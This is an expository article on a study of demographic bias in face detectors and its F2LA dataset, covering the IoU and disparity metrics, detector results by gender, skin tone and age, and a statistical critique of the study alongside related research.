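# Mayank Vatsa's group on demographic bias in face detection models

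## Face detection and the labelled test set the study built

A face detector takes an image and returns a rectangle for each face it finds, without identifying whose face it is. Face recognition is the later step of deciding whose face a rectangle contains, or whether two faces belong to the same person. Researchers have checked recognition systems for unequal accuracy across gender, race and age since at least 2012, but they have studied such bias in detection much less.

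*Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2023) examines whether face detectors miss some groups of people more than others. Surbhi Mittal, Kartik Thakral, Puspita Majumdar, Mayank Vatsa and Richa Singh, of IIT Jodhpur and IIIT Delhi, first released it as a preprint in November 2022. They found large differences by gender and skin tone, along with signs that non-demographic factors contributed to these differences. Most existing image sets lacked the labels for such a test, so they built their own, Fair Face Localization with Attributes (F2LA).

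### From image to identity

Ferreira, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, examined a fraud-control system on the buses of Salvador, Brazil. Cameras photograph each passenger at the turnstile. A detector first looks for a face in the photograph, and a second program then compares that face with the profile of the travel card's holder. Passengers who lend a student discount card to a friend can lose the card.

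If the detector misses a face, the recognition program never receives it, so improving that program will not help. Suppose a detector finds 90% of faces in one group and 80% in another, and the recognition program correctly handles 95% of the faces it receives from either group. The whole system succeeds for 85.5% of faces in the first group and 76% in the second. A test of the recognition program on only the detected faces would show no gap between the groups.

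Bias in face detection can also spread in less obvious ways. In *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, a study from Amazon, Yang, Gupta and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually assemble face datasets by running a detector over many images and keeping the faces it finds, so the faces it misses never reach the next model's training data. Badly placed rectangles do some damage too. When Yang and colleagues ran a classifier of facial attributes on celebrity photographs, it was less accurate with a detector's rectangles than with well-aligned ones.

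Such a classifier performs attribute prediction, which is estimating a characteristic such as age, gender or expression from a person's face. Detection and recognition are separate tasks, though the literature often confuses them with attribute prediction. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known study of bias in face software. It tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender, but did not directly test whether those programs could find the face.

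### Boxes and overlap

A bounding box is the rectangle that a person or a detector draws around a face. Four numbers define it: the horizontal and vertical position of its top left corner, its width and its height. A detector also gives each box a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain a face.

To score a detector, a tester needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as having found a face. The usual rule relies on intersection over union, or IoU, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

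IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The IoU is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for boxes that coincide. If a hand-drawn box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels further right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. Their IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. The tester picks a threshold, t, that the IoU must reach for a face to count as detected. This face is detected at t = 0.5 but missed at t = 0.7.

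A predicted box 120 pixels square, centred on the same hand-drawn box, contains the whole face, so a recognition program would lose nothing. Yet the IoU is 10,000 / 14,400, or 0.69, which again counts as a failure at t = 0.7. The result therefore depends a good deal on whether the annotator ended the face at the hairline or the top of the head, and at the chin or the tip of the beard. Detectors learn to place boxes as the annotators of their training images did, and their overlap scores will fall on a test set annotated differently. If hair, beards or headscarves make that drop larger for some people than for others, the result could look like demographic bias in the detector.

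A detector can miss a face or put a box where there is none. Yang and colleagues noted that these false detections are of little use for comparing groups, since a box without a face in it can't be assigned a gender or skin tone. They therefore measured the share of labelled faces that the detector found, which Mittal and colleagues call detection accuracy and most others call recall.

### Was the question new?

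Mittal and colleagues said they did the study because research on bias had concentrated on recognition and attribute prediction, and because existing work on detection treated the task as a choice between "face" and "non-face". They wrote that bias in how detectors place boxes around faces was "currently unexplored".

The group's own earlier work shows that detection had been neglected. *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the field about a year before the detection study, which its four authors wrote with Thakral. One part of the review is headed "Bias in Face Detection and Recognition", but the studies under it concern recognition and the way models represent faces. The review's table of databases for bias research records whether each one has labels for identity, gender, race and age, but has no column for bounding boxes. The reviewers also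 suspected that some biased predictions arise from characteristics of a face image that are unrelated to demography, and this suspicion carried over into the design of F2LA.

The review discusses one detection study, *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), in which Amini, Soleimany and colleagues trained a network on 400,000 small images, half of them faces. They had already cropped each face to its box, and the network only had to answer 1 for a face and 0 for anything else. They tested it on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, all similar in pose, lighting and expression. This is a reasonable way to study a classifier, but it leaves out the hard part of detection, such as finding a small face turned half away in a street scene. Mittal and colleagues were therefore right about this paper, which Yang and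 colleagues cite as an example of the term "face detection" being misused.

Work from the previous fifteen months contradicts the group's wider claim. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (August 2021), Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson ran the detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 pictures, before and after adding noise, blur or artificial weather. More than half of the pictures were already cropped to a single head. Their main measure was a crude one that counted the faces a system reported in the clean picture and recorded an error if the count changed in the altered one. To check it, they drew boxes by hand on 772 images and scored those at an IoU of 0.5. The two measures correlated at 0.91, which they used to justify leaving box placement out of the main measure.

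Two Brazilian studies followed that autumn. Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Face Detection*, ran five detectors on 550,000 video frames, compared error rates across groups, and found more missed faces among women and older people. In the other study, Ferreira and colleagues had specialists judge by eye whether the detector's box lay on the face in each bus photograph, which is a loose test of localization.

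In January 2022, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) went further and scored the boxes themselves, by gender and age. It used the detector's own output on the clean picture as the reference box, with good reason, since the aim was to isolate the effect of the noise. But this excludes any face the detector misses in the clean picture, so a detector that missed half of one group in the clean pictures could still appear completely unbiased. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the larger version of this work, uses the same kind of reference box and averages its scores over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It came out in the same month as the preprint by Mittal and colleagues.

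The decisive case is Yang and colleagues, who presented their paper at a conference in Oxford in the first days of August 2022. They took WIDER FACE, a public set of 32,203 images with 393,703 hand-drawn face boxes, on which many detectors train. They had people label 37,000 of those faces for gender, age group and skin tone. Then they measured recall for each group over a range of IoU thresholds and reported the standard deviation between groups. That is bias in face localization, against human boxes, three months before the preprint that called the subject unexplored. (Yang and colleagues claimed to be first as well, and in the same passage cited two earlier studies that had measured demographic bias in face detection. They set these aside because an existing detector had selected the faces.)

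Three months is a short interval, so the two groups may well have worked in parallel. F2LA's contribution was narrower than the claim. Its pictures were newly collected, whereas Yang and colleagues had relabelled the benchmark used to train the detectors, and it labelled the conditions of each picture as well as the person in it. Such a set was needed, as Dooley and colleagues had complained in January 2022 that too few images had both hand-drawn boxes and demographic labels.

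### How the group built F2LA

The group crawled the web for images under CC-BY licences, which allow anyone to reuse a work if they credit its creator. Annotators drew a box around each face in LabelImg, a free annotation program, then entered ten attributes per face through an interface the group had built. These attributes include personal characteristics, such as gender, skin tone and age, and circumstances, such as pose and lighting. The circumstances were recorded so that researchers could later check whether detection accuracy was low for a demographic group only because its members had been photographed in profile or in the dark.

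The group labelled skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification of skin into six types, from the palest (I) to the darkest (VI). The skin tone labels also have an "unsure" class, which includes greyscale images. This is sensible, since nobody can reliably judge skin tone from a black-and-white photograph. Greyscale faces are therefore left out of skin tone comparisons but can still count in gender comparisons, so the two don't use exactly the same images.

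Annotators are most likely to use the "unsure" class for faces that are small, blurred or turned away, which detectors are also most likely to miss. Any analysis that leaves these faces out will make detectors look better than they are, and possibly more equal. This problem extends beyond F2LA. Yang and colleagues dropped a face from a comparison when more than one of its three annotators answered "not sure", and Ferreira and colleagues discarded every photograph that a specialist had doubts about.

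F2LA has 1,200 images and 1,774 labelled faces. The group used 1,000 images with 1,486 faces for training and 200 images with 288 faces for testing. These are small numbers for a six-step skin type scale. Spread evenly, the test part would have 48 faces per skin type, and a detection accuracy of 90% measured on 48 faces has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The whole set would have nearly 300 faces per type and, at the same accuracy, a margin of three or four points. Skin types are rarely spread evenly in photographs from the web, so the rarer types will have wider margins.

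### Who decides what a face looks like

The labels in F2LA record how a person appeared to an annotator. For Casual Conversations, the video set that Menezes and colleagues used, Facebook instead asked paid or volunteer participants to state their own age and gender, while raters assigned the skin type.

 All of them were actors who had agreed to appear in a machine-learning dataset.

Perceived labels suit a test of detection because a detector works only from pixels. If it fails on faces that look dark to an annotator, that failure is worth knowing about, however the people pictured would describe themselves. But skin looks darker in dim light, and Dooley and colleagues found in 2021 that dimly lit faces produced more errors. Skin-tone labels judged from a single photograph may therefore include some of the effect of lighting, which no later analysis can fully remove.

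Mittal and colleagues reported no figure for agreement between annotators, which is the more serious omission. Yang and colleagues had three people label each face and took the majority answer, but still warned that many faces fall between neighbouring skin types, such as 3 and 4. Random labelling mistakes shrink the measured gap between groups. If annotators swap 10% of the labels at random between two groups of equal size, a true difference of 10 points in detection accuracy will show up as 8. Systematic mistakes can enlarge a gap or create one. Without an agreement figure, readers cannot tell how large either effect might be.

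Later datasets have differed in how they were labelled. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) again added annotations to WIDER FACE, while the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) lists ancestry among the subjects' self-reported attributes.

### Consent and access

A CC-BY licence comes from the copyright holder, usually the photographer, and does not settle the privacy rights of the people in the picture. A wedding guest whose face ended up in F2LA, labelled with a skin type and a gender, had not agreed to this. Getting consent is harder but possible. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* describes images of consenting subjects, with face boxes from human annotators.

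Open licences have a scientific advantage because they let other researchers inspect and alter the pictures. Ferreira and colleagues could not share their bus photographs under Brazil's data protection law. Dooley and colleagues left Casual Conversations out of their January 2022 study because its terms might have barred them from adding noise to the images, even though its participants had consented. This advantage explains why a group that wanted a public test set would start from CC-BY images, but it does not make up for the missing consent in F2LA.

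Vatsa's group later addressed the ethics of datasets directly in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in August 2024 as *On responsible machine learning datasets emphasizing fairness, privacy and regulatory norms*. The paper calls for an urgent revision of how researchers create datasets, in light of new data protection laws. Of the three concerns in that title, F2LA does best on fairness, because its labels let anyone check its demographic makeup. It does worse on privacy, for the reason just given, and a licence from the photographer would do little to satisfy a regulator concerned about the person photographed.

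The abstract in IIT Jodhpur's record of the paper still gives only one download address for F2LA, on the group's own website. The files may no longer be there, in which case anyone who wants to redraw the boxes or relabel the skin tones would have to ask the group for a copy.

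## Scoring four detectors by gender, skin tone and age

Mittal and colleagues ran four existing detectors on F2LA's 200 test images and compared how many faces each found in different groups. They then retrained one of the four on the other 1,000 images to see whether this would close the gaps. All four detectors missed male faces more often than female ones. The results for skin tone and age are much harder to interpret, mainly because the test set has only 288 faces, with few in each group.

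### The four detectors

MTCNN is the oldest of the four. *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as three small neural networks that run in sequence. P-Net scans the image at several sizes and proposes candidate boxes. R-Net rejects most of the false candidates and corrects the positions of the remaining boxes. O-Net produces the final box and marks five points on the face: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The networks learned to detect faces from the WIDER FACE dataset and to place the five points from photographs of celebrities.

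BlazeFace is Google's face detector for phones. In *BlazeFace* (2019), Bazarevsky, Kartynnik and colleagues trained it on 66,000 images and made separate models for the front and rear cameras. The front-camera model shrinks each picture to 128 × 128 pixels, and its developers evaluated it only on faces that filled more than 20% of the image, as in a selfie. Mittal and colleagues ran this model on ordinary photographs from the web, so its low scores on F2LA may be due as much to the choice of model as to the quality of BlazeFace.

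RetinaFace and DSFD are larger networks that predict all their boxes in a single pass. For *RetinaFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019) marked the five facial points by hand on 84,600 training faces from WIDER FACE, and found that learning to predict them improved detection of difficult faces. For *DSFD*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) started from a similar single-pass design and added a module that enriches the image features, plus a second set of predictions during training.

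Mittal and colleagues used versions of MTCNN, DSFD and RetinaFace that were all trained on WIDER FACE, a dataset Yang and colleagues had found to be demographically skewed. If something in those images puts a group at a disadvantage, all three detectors could have the same bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among detectors trained on separate data would be.

### Detection accuracy and disparity

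Mittal and colleagues calculated each group's detection accuracy at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. To summarise the differences between groups they used the standard deviation of the accuracies, which they called disparity. For K groups with accuracies a₁ to a_K and mean ā:

disparity = √[ (1/K) × Σ (aₖ − ā)² ]

At t = 0.5, MTCNN found 85.47% of female faces and 72.78% of male faces. Each group lies 6.34 points from the mean of 79.13%, so the disparity is 6.34, half the 12.7-point gap between the groups.

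With more than two groups, the disparity no longer determines the gap between the best and worst accuracy. MTCNN's disparity across the six skin types was 8.44 at t = 0.6. The gap would be 16.9 points if three types shared one accuracy and the other three shared another, but 29.2 points if four types were at the mean, with one above it and one equally far below.

There is also a statistical reason not to compare disparities over two groups with disparities over six. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that measures of this kind overstate the true differences between groups. Each group's measured accuracy differs a little from its true accuracy by chance, and this scatter adds to the spread. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, they derived an exact result:

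expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

Their variance divides by K − 1 instead of K, which changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Smaller groups have larger sampling variances, so dividing the same faces among more groups increases the measured disparity even if the detector performs equally well for everyone. Lum and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures they tried overestimated the disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups.

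The effect is large in a set the size of F2LA's test part. If MTCNN's true accuracy at t = 0.6 were 62% for every face, roughly its overall result, chance alone would produce an average disparity of just over 2 points between the two genders, but about 6 points across six skin types with 48 faces each. A disparity of 6 points is therefore about what chance would produce across skin types, but well above what it would produce between genders.

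### Male faces were missed more often

Mittal and colleagues reported percentages by gender but gave neither the number of faces nor any test of significance. The percentages are precise enough to work out the face counts. For example, 85.47% is 100 out of 117 and 72.78% is 123 out of 169, and the other gender results fit the same two totals. The test set therefore had 117 female and 169 male faces, although the group had tried to balance it. The remaining two faces were presumably those whose gender the annotators marked "unsure".

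These counts are enough to calculate a 95% interval for each gap, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the result. The usual formula is the gap plus or minus 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂], where p is a group's accuracy and n its number of faces. The intervals in the last column below use this formula and are not from the paper.

| Detector | t | Female faces found | Male faces found | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
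|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 0.5 | 85.47% | 72.78% | 12.7 | 3 to 22 |
| MTCNN | 0.6 | 70.94% | 56.21% | 14.7 | 4 to 26 |
| BlazeFace | 0.5 | 70.94% | 62.13% | 8.8 | −2 to 20 |
| BlazeFace | 0.6 | 52.99% | 44.38% | 8.6 | −3 to 20 |
| DSFD | 0.5 | 99.15% | 93.49% | 5.7 | 2 to 10 |
| DSFD | 0.6 | 95.73% | 88.76% | 7.0 | 1 to 13 |
| RetinaFace | 0.5 | 90.60% | 85.80% | 4.8 | −3 to 12 |
| RetinaFace | 0.6 | 86.32% | 79.88% | 6.4 | −2 to 15 |

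The gap has the same direction in all eight rows. For MTCNN and DSFD, the interval excludes zero at both thresholds, while the results for BlazeFace and RetinaFace are compatible with no difference. The DSFD interval at t = 0.5 is rough because it depends on one missed female face and 11 missed male faces.

Eight results in the same direction are less convincing than they look, because all eight come from the same 286 faces. A few hard photographs of men would lower the male score for every detector. The formula also assumes that the faces are independent, but 288 faces came from 200 images. People in the same photograph share its lighting and usually stand at a similar distance from the camera, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the next. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

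Later results on much larger sets do support the direction of the gap. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Sony AI's researchers ran MTCNN and RetinaFace on their own FHIBE images, on WIDER FACE and on COCO, a general collection of photographs. They averaged recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Both detectors did better on female faces, or on people who use "she", in all three sets. The difference was 8 points for MTCNN and 5 for RetinaFace on WIDER FACE, but only 3 and 2 on FHIBE, which had more than 5,000 images for each of the two pronouns. (This MTCNN had learned from a different set of faces, so it was not quite the same detector.)

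Menezes and colleagues had found the opposite in video frames, where detectors missed more women. The disadvantage for men is therefore common in photographs but not universal, and its size varies considerably with the images.

### Skin tone and age

At t = 0.6, the disparity across skin tones was 8.44 for MTCNN, 5.85 for BlazeFace and 6.99 for RetinaFace. Mittal and colleagues gave no figure for DSFD in their text. They showed the accuracy for each skin tone only in a bar chart and did not say which fared worst, but wrote that different models favoured different subgroups. A disparity doesn't show which group fared worse, so these figures are not evidence that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, although readers familiar with *Gender Shades* might assume they are.

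It is also unclear whether the "unsure" class was counted as a seventh group. That class holds the greyscale images, on which MTCNN and BlazeFace often failed, so if it was counted, part of the skin-tone disparity would be a difference between colour and black-and-white photographs.

Even without that problem, the skin-tone disparities are close to what chance would produce. If the test faces were spread evenly over six skin types and each detector were equally accurate on all of them, the disparity would still average about 6 points for MTCNN and BlazeFace and 5 for RetinaFace. BlazeFace's reported disparity is no larger than this. The other two are higher, but none of the three would be significant at the 5% level in a standard chi-squared test on the same assumptions. An uneven spread would change these numbers, and very small groups would add more noise. The abstract's claim of "a high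 disparity in detection accuracies across gender and skin-tone" is therefore much better supported for gender than for skin tone.

Sony AI's results show roughly how large skin-tone differences are when each group has hundreds or thousands of images. Applying the disparity formula to its published recall figures gives about 3 points for MTCNN on FHIBE and 2 on WIDER FACE, and less than 1 point for RetinaFace on both. MTCNN did worst on the darkest skin type in each set, with a recall of 0.63 on FHIBE against 0.72 for the second lightest. RetinaFace's recall on FHIBE was 0.79 or 0.80 for every type. Recall averaged over many thresholds is a different measure from accuracy at t = 0.6, but RetinaFace's disparities here are much smaller than the 6.99 reported for it on F2LA, which fits the view that much of that figure was noise. The results also suggest that whether darker-skinned people are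 at a disadvantage depends on the detector.

For age, Mittal and colleagues again relied on a bar chart, with four classes: child, young, middle and old. They wrote that MTCNN did poorly on old and male faces and that BlazeFace behaved similarly. Detectors also did worse on older people in the larger datasets. On FHIBE, MTCNN's recall fell from 0.69 at ages 18 to 29 to 0.64 at 60 and over, and RetinaFace's fell from 0.80 to 0.77. On WIDER FACE, both detectors did worst on the oldest group. FHIBE has no one under 18, so it can't be used to check the results for children.

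### Retraining MTCNN on F2LA

Existing detectors may do badly on a group because their training images included too few of its members. Mittal and colleagues tested a possible remedy by fine-tuning MTCNN (training the finished model further on new images). They chose MTCNN because it is small enough to learn from only 1,000 images. They kept P-Net and all but the last fully connected layer of R-Net unchanged, and trained that layer for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. They did this with the full training set and again with three subsets, one balanced by gender, one by skin tone and one by age.

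Retraining a single layer with the full set raised MTCNN's average accuracy at t = 0.6 from 63.58% to 86.19%. The gain was probably so large partly because the detector had already located many of the missed faces. Of the 108 faces it originally missed at t = 0.6, 45 had counted as found at t = 0.5, so a small correction to the box would have recovered them.

Both genders benefited, but the gap did not close:

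| MTCNN at t = 0.6 | Female faces found | Male faces found | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83 of 117 (70.94%) | 95 of 169 (56.21%) | 14.7 |
| Full training set | 111 of 117 (94.87%) | 131 of 169 (77.51%) | 17.4 |
| Gender-balanced subset | 111 of 117 (94.87%) | 132 of 169 (78.11%) | 16.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced missed female faces from 34 to 6 and missed male faces from 74 to 38. The gender gap widened, but by too little to mean much, since it would not have widened if the detector had found three fewer female faces. At t = 0.5 the gap narrowed slightly, from 12.7 to 11.7 points. The evidence that the gap persisted is stronger. At 17.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 25, it is the clearest demographic difference in the study.

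Balancing the training set by gender changed the outcome by one male face, so a shortage of men in F2LA's training images can't be the main reason for the gap. Balancing might still matter when training a whole detector from scratch, because here P-Net and most of R-Net kept what they had learned from WIDER FACE.

Balancing appeared to work better for skin tone, where the disparity fell from 8.44 before fine-tuning to 6.54 with the full training set and 5.60 with the balanced subset. Some of this decline is expected from MTCNN's higher accuracy alone. When a detector finds nearly all faces, its detection rates differ less between groups by chance, and the average disparity from chance alone falls from about 6 points to 4.5 as MTCNN improves. The 0.94-point drop from balancing is too small to distinguish from noise with about 48 faces per skin type.

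With the age-balanced subset, the disparity at t = 0.7 fell from 6.13 to 3.16. Mittal and colleagues did not report the age disparity for the full training set at that threshold, so the improvement may come more from the extra training than from the balance of ages.

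## Finding out whether demographics cause the gaps

Mittal and colleagues cautioned at the end of their paper that the effects of face size, colour, lighting and pose in their results "may be misattributed to gender or other kinds of bias". Loosely drawn boxes had also lowered the scores for male faces. A condition such as pose is a confounding factor if it makes faces harder to find and is also more common in one group.

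The standard check is to compare men with women under the same conditions, for example using only frontal faces in colour and normal light. F2LA has the labels for this, but the paper reports no such comparison. It gives accuracy by pose and by lighting for all faces together. Those figures are enough to estimate how large a gender gap each condition could have produced.

### Pose and lighting

The table shows the percentage of faces each detector found at t = 0.6. The face counts in the headings follow from the paper's percentages and the total of 288 faces; the paper does not list them.

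| Detector | Frontal (164) | Semi-frontal (99) | Profile (25) | Normal light (249) | Bright (14) | Dim (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 65.85 | 61.62 | 36.00 | 63.86 | 57.14 | 44.00 |
| BlazeFace | 53.66 | 44.44 | 20.00 | 49.00 | 50.00 | 32.00 |
| DSFD | 92.68 | 92.93 | 80.00 | 91.57 | 92.86 | 92.00 |
| RetinaFace | 81.71 | 85.86 | 76.00 | 81.12 | 92.86 | 92.00 |

Profile faces were clearly harder for MTCNN and BlazeFace to detect. MTCNN's gap between frontal and profile faces was 30 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 50. The gap was smaller for DSFD and RetinaFace and could be due to chance, since it comes from five or six missed profile faces.

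Profile views are unlikely to be the main reason the detectors missed more men than women, even though they matter a good deal for two of the detectors. In the most extreme case, all 25 profile faces were male and gender itself made no difference. MTCNN found 9 of those 25 faces and 169 of the other 263, or 64.3%. In this case it would find 64.3% of the women. It would find 60.1% of the 169 men, because it would detect 9 of the 25 in profile and 64.3% of the other 144. That is a gap of 4.2 points, compared with the measured gap of 14.7. The same calculation gives 4.5 of BlazeFace's 8.6 points, 1.9 of DSFD's 7.0 and 1.1 of RetinaFace's 6.4. With a more plausible split of 18 men and 7 women, profile faces would account for little more than one point of MTCNN's gap.

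Lighting explains even less of the gaps. Mittal and colleagues wrote that detectors found brightly lit faces more easily than dim ones. This fits the results for MTCNN and BlazeFace, but DSFD did equally well in all three lighting conditions, and RetinaFace found 23 of the 25 dim faces while missing almost a fifth of those in normal light. Even if every dim face were male, dim light would produce a gap of 2.9 points for MTCNN, and for RetinaFace it would raise the men's detection rate.

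### Greyscale images and face size

The paper also reports that MTCNN and BlazeFace failed on greyscale images, that BlazeFace missed small faces, and that RetinaFace did badly on large ones. It supports these claims with examples of missed faces but gives no rates. Examples of misses can't show that greyscale is a problem without knowing how many greyscale faces the detector found. The claim about BlazeFace and small faces is easy to believe, because Google designed it for selfies.

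Greyscale could matter more than pose for the gender gap, since old press photographs show a lot of men. But to account for MTCNN's whole gap, about 35 of the 169 male faces and none of the female ones would have to be greyscale, even if MTCNN had missed every greyscale face. Anyone with the F2LA files could count the greyscale faces in minutes and compute face sizes from the bounding boxes.

### Does skewed training data explain the pose gap?

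Most faces in WIDER FACE's training images are labeled as having a typical pose and normal illumination. Mittal and colleagues equated "typical" with "frontal" in F2LA and observed that detectors did better on frontal and normally lit faces. They wrote that they could "safely deduce" that the skew in the training data had carried over into performance.

Their own results don't support such a firm conclusion. BlazeFace, the only one of the four detectors they don't list as trained on WIDER FACE, has the largest pose gap, at 34 points. Its training images may also have included few profiles, but the make-up of WIDER FACE isn't evidence of that. Of the three detectors trained on WIDER FACE, only MTCNN did best on frontal faces and in normal light. DSFD and RetinaFace did slightly better on semi-frontal faces than on frontal ones, and both scored lowest in normal light, the condition with the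 most training examples.

Profile faces may be inherently harder to detect, since they show only one eye and half the mouth. To separate this difficulty from the effect of training data, someone would have to train the same detector several times with different proportions of profile faces and test it on the same pictures each time.

### Loosely drawn boxes

When Mittal and colleagues looked at the faces that DSFD and RetinaFace had supposedly missed, they saw that the detections were good. The annotators had left a margin around each face, while the detectors drew their boxes tightly, so the two boxes overlapped too little to count as a match.

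A fixed margin does far more damage to small faces. Suppose the annotator leaves 5 pixels on every side and the detector's box fits the face exactly. For a face 100 pixels across, the hand-drawn box is 110 pixels across and the IoU is 100² / 110² = 0.83. For a 20-pixel face it is 20² / 30² = 0.44, so the face counts as missed at every threshold the group used. In general, for a face of width s and a margin of m pixels:

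IoU = ( s / (s + 2m) )²

With a 5-pixel margin, a perfectly placed tight box fails at t = 0.5 if the face is less than about 24 pixels across, at t = 0.6 if it is less than 34, and at t = 0.7 if it is less than 51. A margin proportional to face size would affect all sizes equally. For example, a margin of 15% of the width on each side gives an IoU of 0.59 for any face, which passes at t = 0.5 and fails at t = 0.6.

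Loose boxes create a gender gap only if they affect one gender more. Mittal and colleagues thought they did, because their example picture shows small male faces. They wrote that it had "severely affected" the male score. One group photograph can matter in a test set this small. At t = 0.5, DSFD missed 11 male faces and one female face. If five of those 11 men were in one picture, leaving them out would cut the gap from 5.7 points to 2.8.

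This is a better explanation for DSFD and RetinaFace than for MTCNN. Retraining on F2LA's boxes should have fitted MTCNN to the annotators' margins, yet men remained 17 points behind. The retraining is an imperfect test, because MTCNN's second network resizes every candidate face to the same dimensions. It would learn one typical margin relative to the face, which would still be too narrow for the smallest faces. Lowering the threshold would be a simpler test. At t = 0.4 the 20-pixel face in the example counts as found, so a gap due only to such boxes should shrink sharply. The group reported no results below t = 0.5.

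### Do detectors miss more men in other datasets?

Other studies used different images, boxes and labels, so a peculiarity of F2LA can't explain their results. The table lists who assigned the labels in each study and which group fared worse.

| Study | Who assigned the labels | Gender | Skin tone or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menezes and colleagues | Participants gave age and gender; raters judged skin type | Women worse with all 5 detectors | Darker skin worse with 4 of 5 |
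| Ferreira and colleagues | The researchers judged gender and race | No overall gender gap stated | Black passengers worse, both men and women |
| Yang and colleagues | Majority of three annotators | Gap of 2 to 3 points, direction shown only in a chart | Darker skin worse |
| Dooley and colleagues | Differed by dataset | Men worse in 19 of 24 tests | Darker skin worse with all 6 detectors |
| Sony AI's researchers | Participants gave pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone | Men worse with both detectors | Depends on the detector |
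| Moussi and colleagues | One annotator judged sex and ethnicity | Men worse by 3 points | Black faces worst |

Dooley and colleagues ran six detectors on pictures from four datasets, giving 24 combinations of detector and dataset. They altered each picture in 15 ways, such as blur, fog or pixelation, at five levels of severity, which produced about five million images. The detectors did worse on masculine-presenting people in 19 combinations and on feminine-presenting people in four, with no significant difference in the remaining one.

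Loose hand-drawn boxes could not have caused this, because the reference boxes were the detector's own output on the clean picture. But the scores measure robustness to noise, not how many faces a detector finds in ordinary pictures. The 24 results also share six detectors and four sets of images, so they are not 24 independent confirmations.

The gender labels varied too. Annotators judged gender in two of the datasets, an algorithm proposed it and people checked it in another, and the participants in Casual Conversations stated their own. (The paper's results section describes all of these labels as the judgement of outside reviewers, contradicting its own account of Casual Conversations.)

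Moussi and colleagues came closest to the comparison that F2LA lacks. They removed every WIDER FACE picture containing a face that was heavily hidden, very blurred, or smaller than 0.15% of the image. They then chose test images so that each group had the same distribution of non-demographic factors. A YOLOv5 detector trained on the remaining pictures had a recall of 0.760 for women and 0.730 for men, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65. This gap is much smaller than MTCNN's on F2LA, but it remained after the matching. The matching depends on the accuracy of the condition labels, and they report no margin of error for the recall figures, each based on three training runs.

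They also trained the detector once without male faces and once without female faces. Without male faces, recall was 0.788 for women and 0.711 for men. Without female faces, it was 0.745 for women and 0.731 for men, so the detector still found a slightly higher share of women than men. Men made up 55% of the full dataset. A shortage of men in the training data is therefore a poor explanation for their lower recall, as the gender-balanced retraining of MTCNN had already suggested.

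*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* offers a more specific explanation. It reports that detectors do better on people who use "she", and cites Mittal and colleagues' study as earlier research consistent with this finding. To look for causes, Sony AI's researchers trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to predict a detector's score on each image from FHIBE's annotations. They picked out the annotations that best predicted the score, then fitted a single tree to see whether each one raised or lowered the score.

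Several of the factors behind the gap, such as distance from the camera, had no obvious connection with gender. For RetinaFace, however, a lack of visible hair was a significant factor. The researchers looked at the pictures and found that men with no visible hair were often bald, while women with no visible hair were usually wearing close-fitting headwear, which left the outline of the face clear.

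If men fare worse because people photograph them in worse poses or lighting, a detector may work equally well for both sexes under the same conditions, and better pictures would close the gap. Better pictures would not remove the effect of baldness, so the detector does work less well for some men, although because of their baldness rather than their sex. Beards could have the same effect. F2LA has labels for facial hair, but Mittal and colleagues reported no results by them.

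Part of the baldness effect may come from box placement. Without a hairline, it is less clear where a face ends, and recall on FHIBE depends heavily on exact placement because it is averaged over IoU thresholds up to 0.95. On a 100-pixel face, a box of the right size shifted sideways by 3 pixels fails at 0.95. Careless annotation is an unlikely cause, since FHIBE's annotators followed WIDER FACE's rules for drawing boxes, and boxes drawn by different annotators overlapped by more than 90% on average. Dooley and colleagues suggested that hair might also matter because it makes a woman's head take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this.

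Menezes and colleagues' result remains the main exception, since all five of their detectors were more likely to miss women. Their 550,000 frames came from only about 365 people. Frames from one video show the same face in nearly the same setting, so the comparison between men and women is much less precise than the number of frames implies. The dataset alone doesn't explain the reversal, because Dooley and colleagues used single frames from the same collection of videos, and their counts and significance tests imply that at least two of the six detectors did worse on men there. Moussi and colleagues noted the conflict between Menezes and Mittal without resolving it.

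Face detectors probably do perform somewhat worse on men than on women in photographs. The gap appears with and without hand-drawn boxes, with self-reported and perceived gender, and after matching for difficulty. The gaps of 2 to 8 points in the larger photographic datasets are a better guide to its size than MTCNN's 14.7-point gap on F2LA, which small faces, loose boxes and chance could all have widened.

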